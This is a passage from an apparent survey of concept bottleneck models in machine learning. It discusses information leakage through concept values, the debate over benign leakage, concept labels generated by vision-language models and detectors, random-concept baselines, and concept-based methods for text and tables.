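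Researchers disagree about whether yes/no values can leak information. Parisini and colleagues say these values cannot leak if the two parts of the model train independently. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as what graded values reveal about the class beyond the yes/no values, so by that definition yes/no values cannot leak. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts that mean nothing to a person captured a surprising amount about the images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns about leakage through irrelevant concepts.

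Much of this dispute is about how to define leakage. Twenty yes/no values have over a million combinations, enough to work as a code for the image. If each value matches its label, nothing has leaked in the sense that Parisini and colleagues measure, but the prediction may still depend on a combination that no expert would recognise as a reason.

### Side channels and concept embeddings

Other remedies encode the extra information separately from the named concepts. As Sinha and Zhang describe, Sawada and Nakamura add unlabelled concepts to the bottleneck and learn them as a self-explaining neural network does, while Havasi and colleagues add a side channel from the image to the task predictor. Both methods are meant to keep the extra information out of the named concepts by letting the network encode it elsewhere.

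Mahinpei and colleagues found that an unlabelled value added to hold a missing concept doesn't reliably do so. In their test with three numbers, it held the missing concept in some training runs but not in others, and it sometimes held information about the named concepts instead. A side channel like this also weakens the explanation and makes corrections less effective. Debot and Marra's penalty limits this only to the extent that the named concepts are enough to make the prediction.

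Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, represent each concept by vectors instead of a single number. For every photograph, the network computes one vector v⁺ for "striped chest present" and another, v⁻, for "striped chest absent". It also estimates the probability p that the chest is striped, and it passes on a mixture:

p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

When a user sees stripes and sets p to 1, the task predictor receives only v⁺. During training, the method sets randomly chosen probabilities to their true values so that the network learns to respond to these corrections.

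These models are often about as accurate as ordinary networks. But the concept labels constrain only p, so the two vectors can carry almost any information about the photograph. Parisini and colleagues, who used vectors of 16 numbers, cite earlier results in which removing up to 90% of the CUB concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. That would be hard to explain if the named concepts produced the answer. Raising λ helps in a bottleneck model, but here the vectors carried more information about other concepts when λ was raised.

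Parisini and colleagues also found that a good response to corrections can be misleading. On two of five datasets, the vector that matched the true label revealed more about the class than the other vector. For a striped bird, v⁺ would then carry more information about the species than v⁻, beyond the fact that the bird has stripes. Setting p to 1 improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector.

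### Penalties on extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the loss function. The concept loss requires each value to be enough to predict its concept, but does not require it to exclude other information. The value for "striped chest" could in principle encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the loss.

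A small extra function predicts the encoder's internal value for a concept from the concept label alone, and a penalty grows with the prediction error. If the encoder returns 0.9 for one striped bird and 0.7 for another, the function can't match both values because the birds have the same label, so the penalty pushes the two values together.

To test this, they withheld the labels for some properties and measured how much the network still encoded about them. On MPI3D, a dataset of images with known underlying factors, the network had to name an object's shape, and the withheld property was a horizontal position. The second column shows the share of the uncertainty about that position that the network's values removed, beyond what the concepts explain.

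| Model | MPI3D: withheld information | MPI3D: task accuracy | CUB: task accuracy | CUB: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 77.4% | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 99.9% | 77.6% | 96.3% |
| With weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 78.3% | 96.3% |
| With medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 77.4% | 96.1% |
| With strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 73.5% | 95.8% |

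The ordinary bottleneck model kept most of the withheld information and almost always predicted the shape correctly. With the strong penalty, its accuracy fell to 24.9%, about the same as for models limited to yes/no values. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard this drop as a failure, because the concepts in this task contain little information about shape and the earlier accuracy came from other information. On CUB, where the concepts are more informative, a weak penalty did not reduce accuracy and a strong one reduced it by about four points. On the complex photographs of CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty only reduced the withheld information from 18.5% to 17.6%.

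Galliamov and colleagues report that a related penalty usually raises accuracy. On CUB, it raised the jointly trained model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%, and on aPY, another dataset with labelled attributes, from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. The results on AwA2 were mixed.

Almudévar and colleagues penalise whatever the label does not explain, while Galliamov and colleagues penalise information about the image in general and reward information about the class. The second method would discourage an encoder from recording the background, but a difference between 0.9 and 0.7 that separates two species might survive because it helps with the task. Galliamov and colleagues do report less leakage overall. Still, a gain in accuracy alone does not show that the concepts have become purer.

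### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A strict bottleneck can match an ordinary network only if its concepts cover everything in the image that matters for the task. People can rarely list all those concepts in advance, let alone label them in every image. If "scales" is missing from the list, a strict model may be unable to recognise a reptile, however well it detects the other concepts. An accurate model must then let the missing information through some other way.

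Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must make up for what the concepts lack, and it must be separate from the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting a concept. The sparrow model's leakage fails the second condition because the extra information is in the number that the birdwatcher overwrites.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss to encourage benign leakage. During training, the method sets all the concepts to their true values and penalises any mistakes the model still makes on the task. The model therefore has to learn to use correct concept values together with the extra information. The hypothesis is that this also keeps the concept values and the extra information separate, because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first.

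The main test used CUB with 22 of its 112 concepts. The leaky model had a bottleneck of those 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled values, while the strict model was an independently trained bottleneck model with only the 22 concepts. The leaky model identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the strict model. They detected the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model gained more from corrections to its concept predictions.

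Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two strict models with different random starting values. Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the strict one does.

The results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The weights are less convincing, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The leaky model's accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher than the strict one's, so the unlabelled values probably decided the answer for many birds. Missing concepts may not fully explain the strict model's low accuracy, either. When Parisini and colleagues gave a predictor the true values of 22 CUB concepts, it identified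 83.6% of species, which suggests that errors in detecting the concepts also mattered.

### Where the two sides differ

Both sides accept that incomplete concept sets cause leakage, that leakage raises accuracy, and that some leaky models respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that other leaky models hardly respond to corrections. Networks may also leak information about misleading shortcuts, Espinosa Zarlenga concedes, though other neural networks have that problem too.

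Researchers disagree about what an explanation has to cover. For Parisini and colleagues, a model is interpretable if a person can trace its output to the concept values alone. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local tissue sample, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body. A model that encodes signs of spread in its value for tumour grade may recommend the right treatment, but a doctor cannot check its reasoning or safely correct the grade. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if the concepts are insufficient and no more labels are available, the task does not suit a concept-based model.

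Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, since experts often explain their own decisions only partly, and that a strict model with the same concepts is less accurate and explains no more. A strict model explains no more about why a bird belongs to its species, but it does explain more about why the model gave its answer, because its concept values completely determine that answer, even when that answer is wrong.

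Finding the missing concepts is one way to narrow the disagreement. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several predictors on the true concept labels before building the model. If even the most flexible predictor is inaccurate, that suggests a concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues see a similar warning when graded concept values work much better than yes/no values. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions among the known concepts. For example, someone who believes the Earth is flat expects that moving closer to the North Pole always means moving away from the South Pole. Descending towards the Earth's centre brings a traveller closer to both, which reveals that "depth" is missing. Their method searches a network's unlabelled features for directions that disturb the known concepts in this way, but a person still has to identify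 the missing concept.

The proposed designs also differ less than the arguments do. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate variable for whatever the concepts miss, so that the values of the named concepts can stay free of extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage require much the same separation. In such a model, a user could at least apply Debot and Marra's test of holding the unnamed part fixed, which is impossible when the extra information is inside the value for "striped chest".

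## Concept labels made by other AI models

Leakage gets worse when concepts are missing, and adding concepts usually means labelling more images. In many recent designs, a language model proposes the concepts and a vision-language model scores how well each one fits each photograph, so nobody has to mark which birds have a striped chest. But the vision-language model learned what "striped" looks like from a huge collection of captioned images, and people wrote most of those captions. These designs still depend on human annotation, through the vision-language model's training data, and the quality of that model's labels limits the quality of the concepts.

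### From class names to a concept layer

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with the names of the classes and a finished image network, the backbone, which they leave unchanged. Their method has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
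2. Filters delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that nearly repeat a class name or another phrase, and phrases that fit none of the training images well.
3. CLIP, a vision-language model, turns every image and every phrase into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the score for how well the phrase fits the image.
4. A new layer on top of the backbone learns to compute one value per concept that rises and falls with CLIP's scores for that phrase.
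5. A linear task predictor learns to compute the class from the concept values. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, which leaves 25 to 35 concepts per class.

The filter for class names prevents explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat".

The fourth step takes the place of the usual concept loss. For each concept there are two lists with one number per training image: the new layer's values, q, and CLIP's scores, p. The method shifts and rescales both lists so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then cubes every number and adjusts the layer to increase the cosine similarity of the two lists:

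similarity = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖)

Cubing the scores turns 2 into 8 but 0.5 into 0.125, so the images with the most extreme scores count most. If the similarity on held-out images stays below 0.45, the method drops the concept.

| Dataset | Concepts | Standard network | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% |
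| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% |

Accuracy fell by two to five percentage points. ImageNet has over a million training images, so labelling 4,505 concepts by hand would take more than four billion labels. The whole procedure took at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

The earlier post hoc concept bottleneck model, which Yuksekgonul and others introduced in 2022, also leaves the backbone unchanged. It uses a separate set of labelled images to find a direction in the backbone's representation for each concept, much as T-CAV does. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the vectors for the phrases can serve as the directions, so no labelled images are needed. Oikarinen and colleagues list the post hoc model's accuracy on CUB as 59.6%, well below the label-free model's.

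People can still correct a label-free model's concepts. In one example, the model misclassified a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a kind of hat, because the concept "a hat" had a value of 2.70. Setting that value to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". But Park points out that these concepts are never yes-or-no labels, so a correction has to replace one score with another. If the model failed to detect a striped chest, the person correcting it would have to decide what number to enter.

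Oikarinen and colleagues say the method works best where CLIP works well, and still recommend human labels for specialised data such as medical images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the approach to detect a collapsed lung in chest images. GPT-4o proposes the concepts, and a version of CLIP trained on medical images scores them. This avoids the need for new concept labels, but only because a specialised vision-language model already existed.

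### Requiring a place in the image

CLIP gives one score for the whole image, and related phrases tend to receive similar scores. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) found that CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" were strongly correlated on pictures of cats, dogs and cars. The score for "tail" was high even for photographs that showed only a cat's face. Language models also propose concepts that no photograph can show, such as "loud music" in the label-free model.

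*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) addresses both problems by replacing CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts written descriptions. Given a photograph and a phrase such as "striped chest", the detector draws a box around each matching region and gives each box a confidence score. A concept counts as present in an image if at least one box passes a confidence threshold, and the method discards any concept that the detector doesn't find in any image. The method then trains the concept layer to predict these yes-or-no labels with cross-entropy loss. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept, which encourages the layer to use the region that shows the concept.

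The detector searches each photograph only for the phrases that the language model listed for that photograph's class. If the list for song sparrows omitted "striped chest", every song sparrow would be labelled as lacking one, even if its stripes were clearly visible. The labels therefore depend partly on the species, as CUB's standard labels do.

Srivastava and colleagues also limit the task predictor to an average of five concepts per class, so that a person can read the whole explanation. Showing only the top five concepts of a larger model is not equivalent. When they kept only the five largest weights for each class in the label-free model, 49% of its predictions on CUB changed. That model also relied more on the absence of features. About 23% of the concepts in its top-five explanations were negative, such as "NOT a brown and white color scheme", compared with 0.6% for VLG-CBM.

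### Random concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues found that their filters hardly affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.3% with all the filters and 86.6% with none. They took this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that accuracy depends little on which phrases the model uses. Tests with meaningless concepts, including Tapli and colleagues' test with random strings of letters, support this second interpretation.

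Srivastava and colleagues prove why this can happen when the concept layer and the task predictor are both linear. Suppose the backbone describes an image by two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" happen to equal a + 2b and 3a − b. Anyone with the two concept values can solve for a and b, so a linear predictor can use them to reproduce any linear classifier of the original numbers. In general, take a backbone with d features and k concepts with random weights. The average squared error in reproducing a classifier with weights w is at most

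λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. This limit falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a network's features usually vary in far fewer than d independent ways, so a modest number of random concepts may preserve nearly all their information. On CIFAR-100, models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random ones.

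Limiting each class to a few concepts should make random concepts less useful. The table shows the accuracies Srivastava and colleagues measured with an average of five concepts per class.

| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
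| CUB, network trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In the first three rows, the limit works as intended, and the real concepts do better than the random ones. In the last row, random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. The backbone in that row had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so even arbitrary mixtures of its features contain much information about the species. High accuracy on CUB with this backbone is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful, even with only five concepts per class.

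In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) give the example of a model that recognises cats partly by "body paint" and "doors", which are vehicle concepts. They arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. Once the model has classified an image as an animal, the concepts for telling vehicles apart have little influence. They report that the tree model is about as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck with the same total number of concepts, and that it benefits less from random concepts.

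Tapli and colleagues propose checking a list of concepts before training. They convert an image's scores for all the phrases in the list into shares c₁, c₂, … that add up to 1, and compute their entropy, −Σ cⱼ log cⱼ. With four phrases, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.59, while four equal shares give 1.39. A low average entropy across images means that a few phrases stand out for each image, which they expect of a relevant list. The measure cannot show whether those phrases are the right ones, which requires true labels.

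### Machine labels compared with human labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three models with human or known labels on three datasets: Shapes3D (computer-drawn objects), CelebA (celebrity faces) and CUB (birds). Every model used the dataset's existing concepts, so the comparison tests the labels and not the choice of concept phrases. In the table, precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that it finds, both averaged over the concepts. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

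| Source of labels | Shapes3D: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The labels were worst on Shapes3D, even though its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that its drawings differ too much from the images the vision-language models were trained on. They add that larger models might do better, but that developers rarely use them for labelling because of the cost.

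The CUB figures for Grounding DINO look too high. CUB's standard labels describe the typical bird of each species, so a detector that reported exactly what each photograph shows could hardly match them so closely. Srivastava and colleagues ran the same detector against the same human labels and found a precision of only 72%, with a recall of 97%. The restriction to phrases for the right class may explain the higher figures. If the detector only looks for concepts that the species is known to have, nearly every concept it reports on CUB will count as correct.

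Debole and colleagues then trained bottleneck models on the different labels. They scored the concepts by how reliably a model gives a higher value to an image that shows a concept than to one that doesn't. They scored the final answers by F1, which combines precision and recall. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Human or known labels: answer / concepts | Label-free model: answer / concepts | VLG-CBM: answer / concepts |
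|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| CUB | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free model's answers were about as good as those of the model with human labels on all three datasets, but its concepts were much worse. VLG-CBM had far better concepts than the label-free model on CUB and slightly worse ones on the other two datasets. Random values would score about 0.5, so a concept score of 0.25 would mean that the model usually gets a concept backwards. That seems unlikely across so many concepts and may reflect how the researchers calculated the score, so the gap between the models is more informative than the exact values.

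### Why the kind of error matters

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested machine labels on Elements, a set of simple drawings in which every concept is known. Each image shows one object, such as a red striped square, and the task is to classify it as one of 36 kinds. They paired each concept layer with two task predictors. One was trained on the layer's values in the usual way, so it could adapt to mistakes in them. The other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if the values matched the concepts they were named after.

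| Source of concept labels | Correct concept values | Accuracy, trained predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The trained predictor was nearly perfect in every row, so ordinary accuracy would have revealed none of these failures. Grounding DINO got 85% of the concept values right, but the rule hardly did better than guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present, but it could still be right about most of the list because most concepts are absent from any one image.

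Random errors did little harm here. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, 75% of striped objects still carry the label "striped", compared with 25% of plain ones, and with enough examples the layer can learn the difference. Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition. Let δ(x) be the machine label minus the true label for an image x, and let f(x) be the backbone's features. Training on the machine labels gives the same concept layer as training on true labels if

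average of δ(x) × f(x) = 0

for every feature. This holds if the labels are right, or if the errors have nothing to do with what the backbone detects. It fails if a vision-language model reports "boat" whenever it detects water, because the errors then follow the features for water and the layer learns to respond to water. The errors from all three vision models were systematic in this sense.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Park, Mun and colleagues, in which random errors sharply reduced accuracy on CUB. CUB's small number of examples may explain the difference. It has fewer than 6,000 training photographs and 112 concepts, most of them rare, so random errors have less chance to average out.

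The last row of the table concerns the original post hoc design, which learns its concepts from a separate set of labelled images. Even with perfect labels, "striped" learned from abstract patterns did not carry over well to striped objects. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on the backbone's features to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it did so, the worse the concepts carried over, with a correlation above 0.9. This check for poor transfer needs no concept labels for the task.

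### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine a vision-language model with a small number of human labels. They start from the observation that such a model can score an individual phrase badly and yet place similar images close together. Their method ignores the scores and uses only the positions. People label all the concepts in a few images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to the images nearby. The similarity of two images depends on the distance between their vectors:

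similarity = α² × exp(−distance² / 2ρ²)

The method fits the constants α and ρ to the data. If both are 1, two photographs at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.88, and two at a distance of 2 have a similarity of 0.14. Labelling one bird "striped chest" therefore strongly affects the estimates for nearby photographs and barely affects those for distant ones. A linear task predictor then learns from the estimated concepts for all the training images, including the unlabelled ones.

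On four datasets, labelling as little as 1% of the images gave more accurate concepts than methods that rely on a vision-language model alone. For a training set the size of CUB's, 1% is about 60 photographs. Labelling them for 112 concepts takes about 6,600 labels, compared with 660,000 for the full set. Sixty photographs could not include all 200 species, so the result would depend on how well concepts carry over from one species to another.

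The Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high for images far from any labelled one. Debole and colleagues use this estimate to choose which concepts a person should label next, and report that doing so reduces the number of labels needed. The method requires access to the vision-language model's internal vectors, so it can't be used with models that return only text.

### Discovering concepts before naming them

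These methods all start with a list of phrases, whereas discover-then-name methods find concepts in the images first and name them afterwards. Tapli and colleagues describe a design by Rao and others (2024) in which a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild CLIP's image vectors from a small number of active values. Each value has its own direction in CLIP's space and is named with the word or phrase whose vector is closest to that direction. A linear predictor then uses the values to classify the image.

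This automates the naming that people did for BotCL. It can also find concepts that no language model proposed. But some phrase will always be closest, even if it describes the concept poorly, and no human or detector checks it against the images. Debole and colleagues also point out that users cannot choose the concepts in advance. A doctor, for example, could not ask for a diagnosis in terms of ten standard signs.

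### Learned in training or fitted afterwards

Most of these designs add a layer to an already trained vision network, rather than learning concepts during that network's training.

| Design | Source of the concept values | Does the backbone learn the concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck with machine labels | Network trained on another model's yes-or-no labels | Yes, if training adjusts the whole network |
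| Post hoc bottleneck | Directions from labelled images or phrases | No |
| Label-free model | Layer fitted to CLIP's scores | No |
| VLG-CBM | Layer fitted to a detector's labels | No |
| Few human labels | Gaussian processes fitted to human labels | No |
| Discover-then-name | Sparse autoencoder fitted to CLIP's vectors | No |

Schmalwasser and colleagues count the label-free model and VLG-CBM as post hoc. Unlike a saliency map, which is also a post hoc explanation, each is a new model that computes its answer from concept values. The explanation applies to the new model, not the network it was built from. On ImageNet, the label-free model was about four percentage points less accurate than the standard network, so the two must give different answers for at least about 4% of the images.

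These methods take little compute to train because they leave the backbone unchanged, but this also limits them. If the backbone's features do not separate striped chests from plain ones, a linear layer on top cannot distinguish them either, and the label-free method will probably drop the concept. Training the whole network on machine labels could teach it to detect the stripes, but it could equally teach it to detect water and label it as a boat.

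## Why images came first, and what other inputs need

Most of the machine-made concept labels described so far come from models such as CLIP, which connect phrases with pictures. This fits premise 3, that annotation and suitable self-supervision are available mainly for images and similar inputs. The survey by Poeta and colleagues fits it too. Of the survey's 26 networks with built-in concepts, three accept tables and one accepts graphs, but these networks all accept images as well. None of the 26 accepts time series such as heart recordings.

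### What makes images convenient

The parts of an image are visible and have a location, so a person can point to a striped chest and a detector can draw a box around it. Text is similar, because a passage about a beer's aroma has a beginning and an end. Time series are harder to label this way. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* that a flat stretch of signal may be normal after a quiet period but surprising after a spike, even if the two stretches look identical. In a molecule, a ring of atoms has a location, but how readily the substance dissolves in fat depends on the whole molecule.

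Image researchers also have datasets with attribute labels. Besides CUB, Poeta and colleagues list BRODEN, which has over 1,000 concepts ranging from textures to scenes. They found only one text dataset with explicit concept labels, CEBaB, whose restaurant reviews are labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance. Their count leaves out labels that exist for other reasons but can serve as concept labels. For example, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* also uses beer and hotel reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as taste or cleanliness. In many tables, the columns are already named properties.

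Cropping or rotating a photograph usually doesn't change what object it shows, and both contrastive losses and rotation prediction depend on this. With other inputs, a small change is more likely to alter what the input represents. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, changing a blood-test result makes the record describe a different patient, and removing an atom from a molecule makes a different substance. But text and time series have an order, so a network can learn by predicting what comes next, without anyone having to decide which changes are harmless.

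Finally, vision-language models can score how well a phrase fits a picture. For text, a simpler method is to turn the phrase and the document into vectors with an embedding model and compare them. For molecules, chemistry software can calculate many properties directly. For time series, Abeywickrama and colleagues use no such scorer and name their concepts only after training.

### Finding concepts in text

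*Rationalization through Concepts* describes ConRAT, a network that learns unlabelled concepts as passages of a review. Its main test used 60,000 beer reviews, and the only training label was whether the overall rating was good or bad. For each review, the network works in three steps:

1. It selects one passage of fixed length, 10 or 20 words, for each of ten concepts.
2. It decides which concepts the review mentions and drops the passages for the others.
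3. It computes class scores from each remaining passage separately and adds them up, with a learned weight for each concept.

Two penalties keep the concepts distinct. One grows with the square of the number of words that two passages share, and the other with the similarity of the passages' internal representations. In a five-concept version, removing either penalty raised accuracy by more than one percentage point but made the passages a much worse match for the aspects that people had marked. This further supports the weaker form of premise 1, since choosing a network by the task label alone would favour the one with less recognisable concepts.

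People had marked which sentences in 994 reviews were about appearance, aroma, palate, taste or the overall impression. The researchers kept the five concepts whose passages overlapped least and matched each by hand to the closest aspect. With 20-word passages, 50% of the selected words were in sentences about the matching aspect, compared with 42% for the best competing method, which was trained on the rating for each aspect separately. The share was 75% for the overall impression but 29% for palate.

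ConRAT predicted the overall rating with 91.4% accuracy, the same as an ordinary network that used the whole review. Part of this came from training ConRAT to imitate that network, which raised the five-concept version's accuracy from 86.5% to 89.6%.

In a test of understanding, crowd workers saw a single passage and guessed its aspect and whether the opinion was positive. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time. Workers did better with ConRAT's passages than with those from four other methods, and made the most mistakes on aroma and palate. A passage is easy to read, but it doesn't show how the network turned those words into a score. The network also uses the entire review to choose the passage, so the choice may carry information that the words themselves do not.

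ECO-Concept, the method in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, makes understandability part of the training. It learns 20 concepts and gives each word an attention value between 0 and 1 for each concept. A concept's value is the sum of its attention over all the words, and a linear layer computes the answer from these concept values alone. The first stage of training uses consistency and distinctiveness losses much like BotCL's.

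In the second stage, GPT-4o takes the ten texts with the highest attention for a concept and either summarises what the highlighted words have in common or labels them unrelated. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, uses only the summary to mark matching words in other texts. The loss is the squared difference between these marks and the network's attention, with more weight on concepts that matter more for the prediction.

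Suppose a concept has the summary "nutty aroma" and the network's attention is 0.9 for "roasted", 0.8 for "hazelnuts", 0.1 for "and" and 0.6 for "expensive". If GPT-4o-mini marks only the first two words, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.36. Training then mainly lowers the attention on "expensive". For a concept with no consistent meaning, every mark is zero, so training makes the whole concept less active.

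On all seven text tasks, which included film reviews, news topics and the purposes of scientific citations, ECO-Concept was at least as accurate as RoBERTa, the ordinary language model it builds on. On the three datasets with concept labels, it also slightly outperformed a concept bottleneck model trained on those labels. Between 60% and 85% of its 20 concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the task, so at least three were unclear on every task.

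Training rewards concepts that a language model can summarise, so tests with people are more informative. Participants saw four highlighted texts and tried to pick the one that did not share a concept with the others. They were right 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept and 35% to 75% with ProtoTEx, an earlier self-explaining method. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Participants also predicted the network's answers. Their accuracy rose from 80.8% without explanations to 98.3% with them on beer reviews, and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news. But the explanations showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so participants may have been able to read the answer from the contributions without understanding the concepts.

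ECO-Concept is hard to classify under premise 2, which allows only annotation and self-supervision as sources of meaning. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance, but a language model names them during training and then labels individual words, so the labels depend on what the network has already discovered.

### Scoring phrases against text

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the label-free method to text. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A sentence-embedding model then scores how closely each text matches each concept, and a language model with an added concept layer learns to reproduce the scores. Unlike the label-free image method, this method also trains the backbone on the concepts.

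Scoring concepts with an embedding model is fast enough to make large datasets practical. For DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries with 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would take about 267 million queries. The embedding model scored them in about 1.6 hours.

Before training, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero if the score is negative or if ChatGPT proposed the concept for a class other than the text's own. The table shows how this correction affects accuracy.

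| Dataset | Ordinary network | Concept model, original scores | Concept model, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction removes nearly all of the gap, but it also makes the concept labels reveal the class. For example, a positive review might praise the food and complain about the price. "Overpriced" is a concept for negative reviews, so the correction sets its score to zero even though the review mentions the problem. Every concept with a score above zero then belongs to the right class. A concept layer that reproduced these labels perfectly would therefore reveal the class, but so would one that confused all the concepts within that class. CUB's species-level labels have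 a similar flaw, and in both cases high accuracy is weak evidence that the network detects the named properties.

One of the paper's experiments is consistent with this concern. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as saying something was overpriced. For the other 21%, the concept value may have reflected general dissatisfaction.

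People still found the concepts fairly understandable. Crowd workers rated, from 1 to 5, how well the texts that most strongly activated each concept matched its name. The average was 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a model that learned from a language model's labels. The comparison model had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset because labelling more would have cost too much, so the difference may partly reflect the amount of data.

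Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text. Because a few concepts can't determine the next word, this version has unlabelled units beside the concept layer, which makes it a side-channel model. To keep concept information out of these units, they trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the units while training the units to make the classifier's predictions uninformative.

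They then set one concept, such as "sport", to a high value and checked whether the generated text matched it. The text matched 76% to 95% of the time on the four datasets, compared with 21% to 69% without the extra training. The concepts were the datasets' class labels, at most 14 per model, far fewer than in the later language model Steerling-8B. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the method for relying on another language model to propose concepts and for being tied to a single task.

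### Tables and health records

Tables may not need a concept encoder. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the raw inputs are a natural basis for explanations when there are few of them and each has a meaning. In their COMPAS experiment, the concepts were columns such as the number of prior offences. The network was 82.0% accurate, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression, which uses the same weights for everyone. With the stability penalty, the network also gave more consistent explanations for two people whose records differed only in race.

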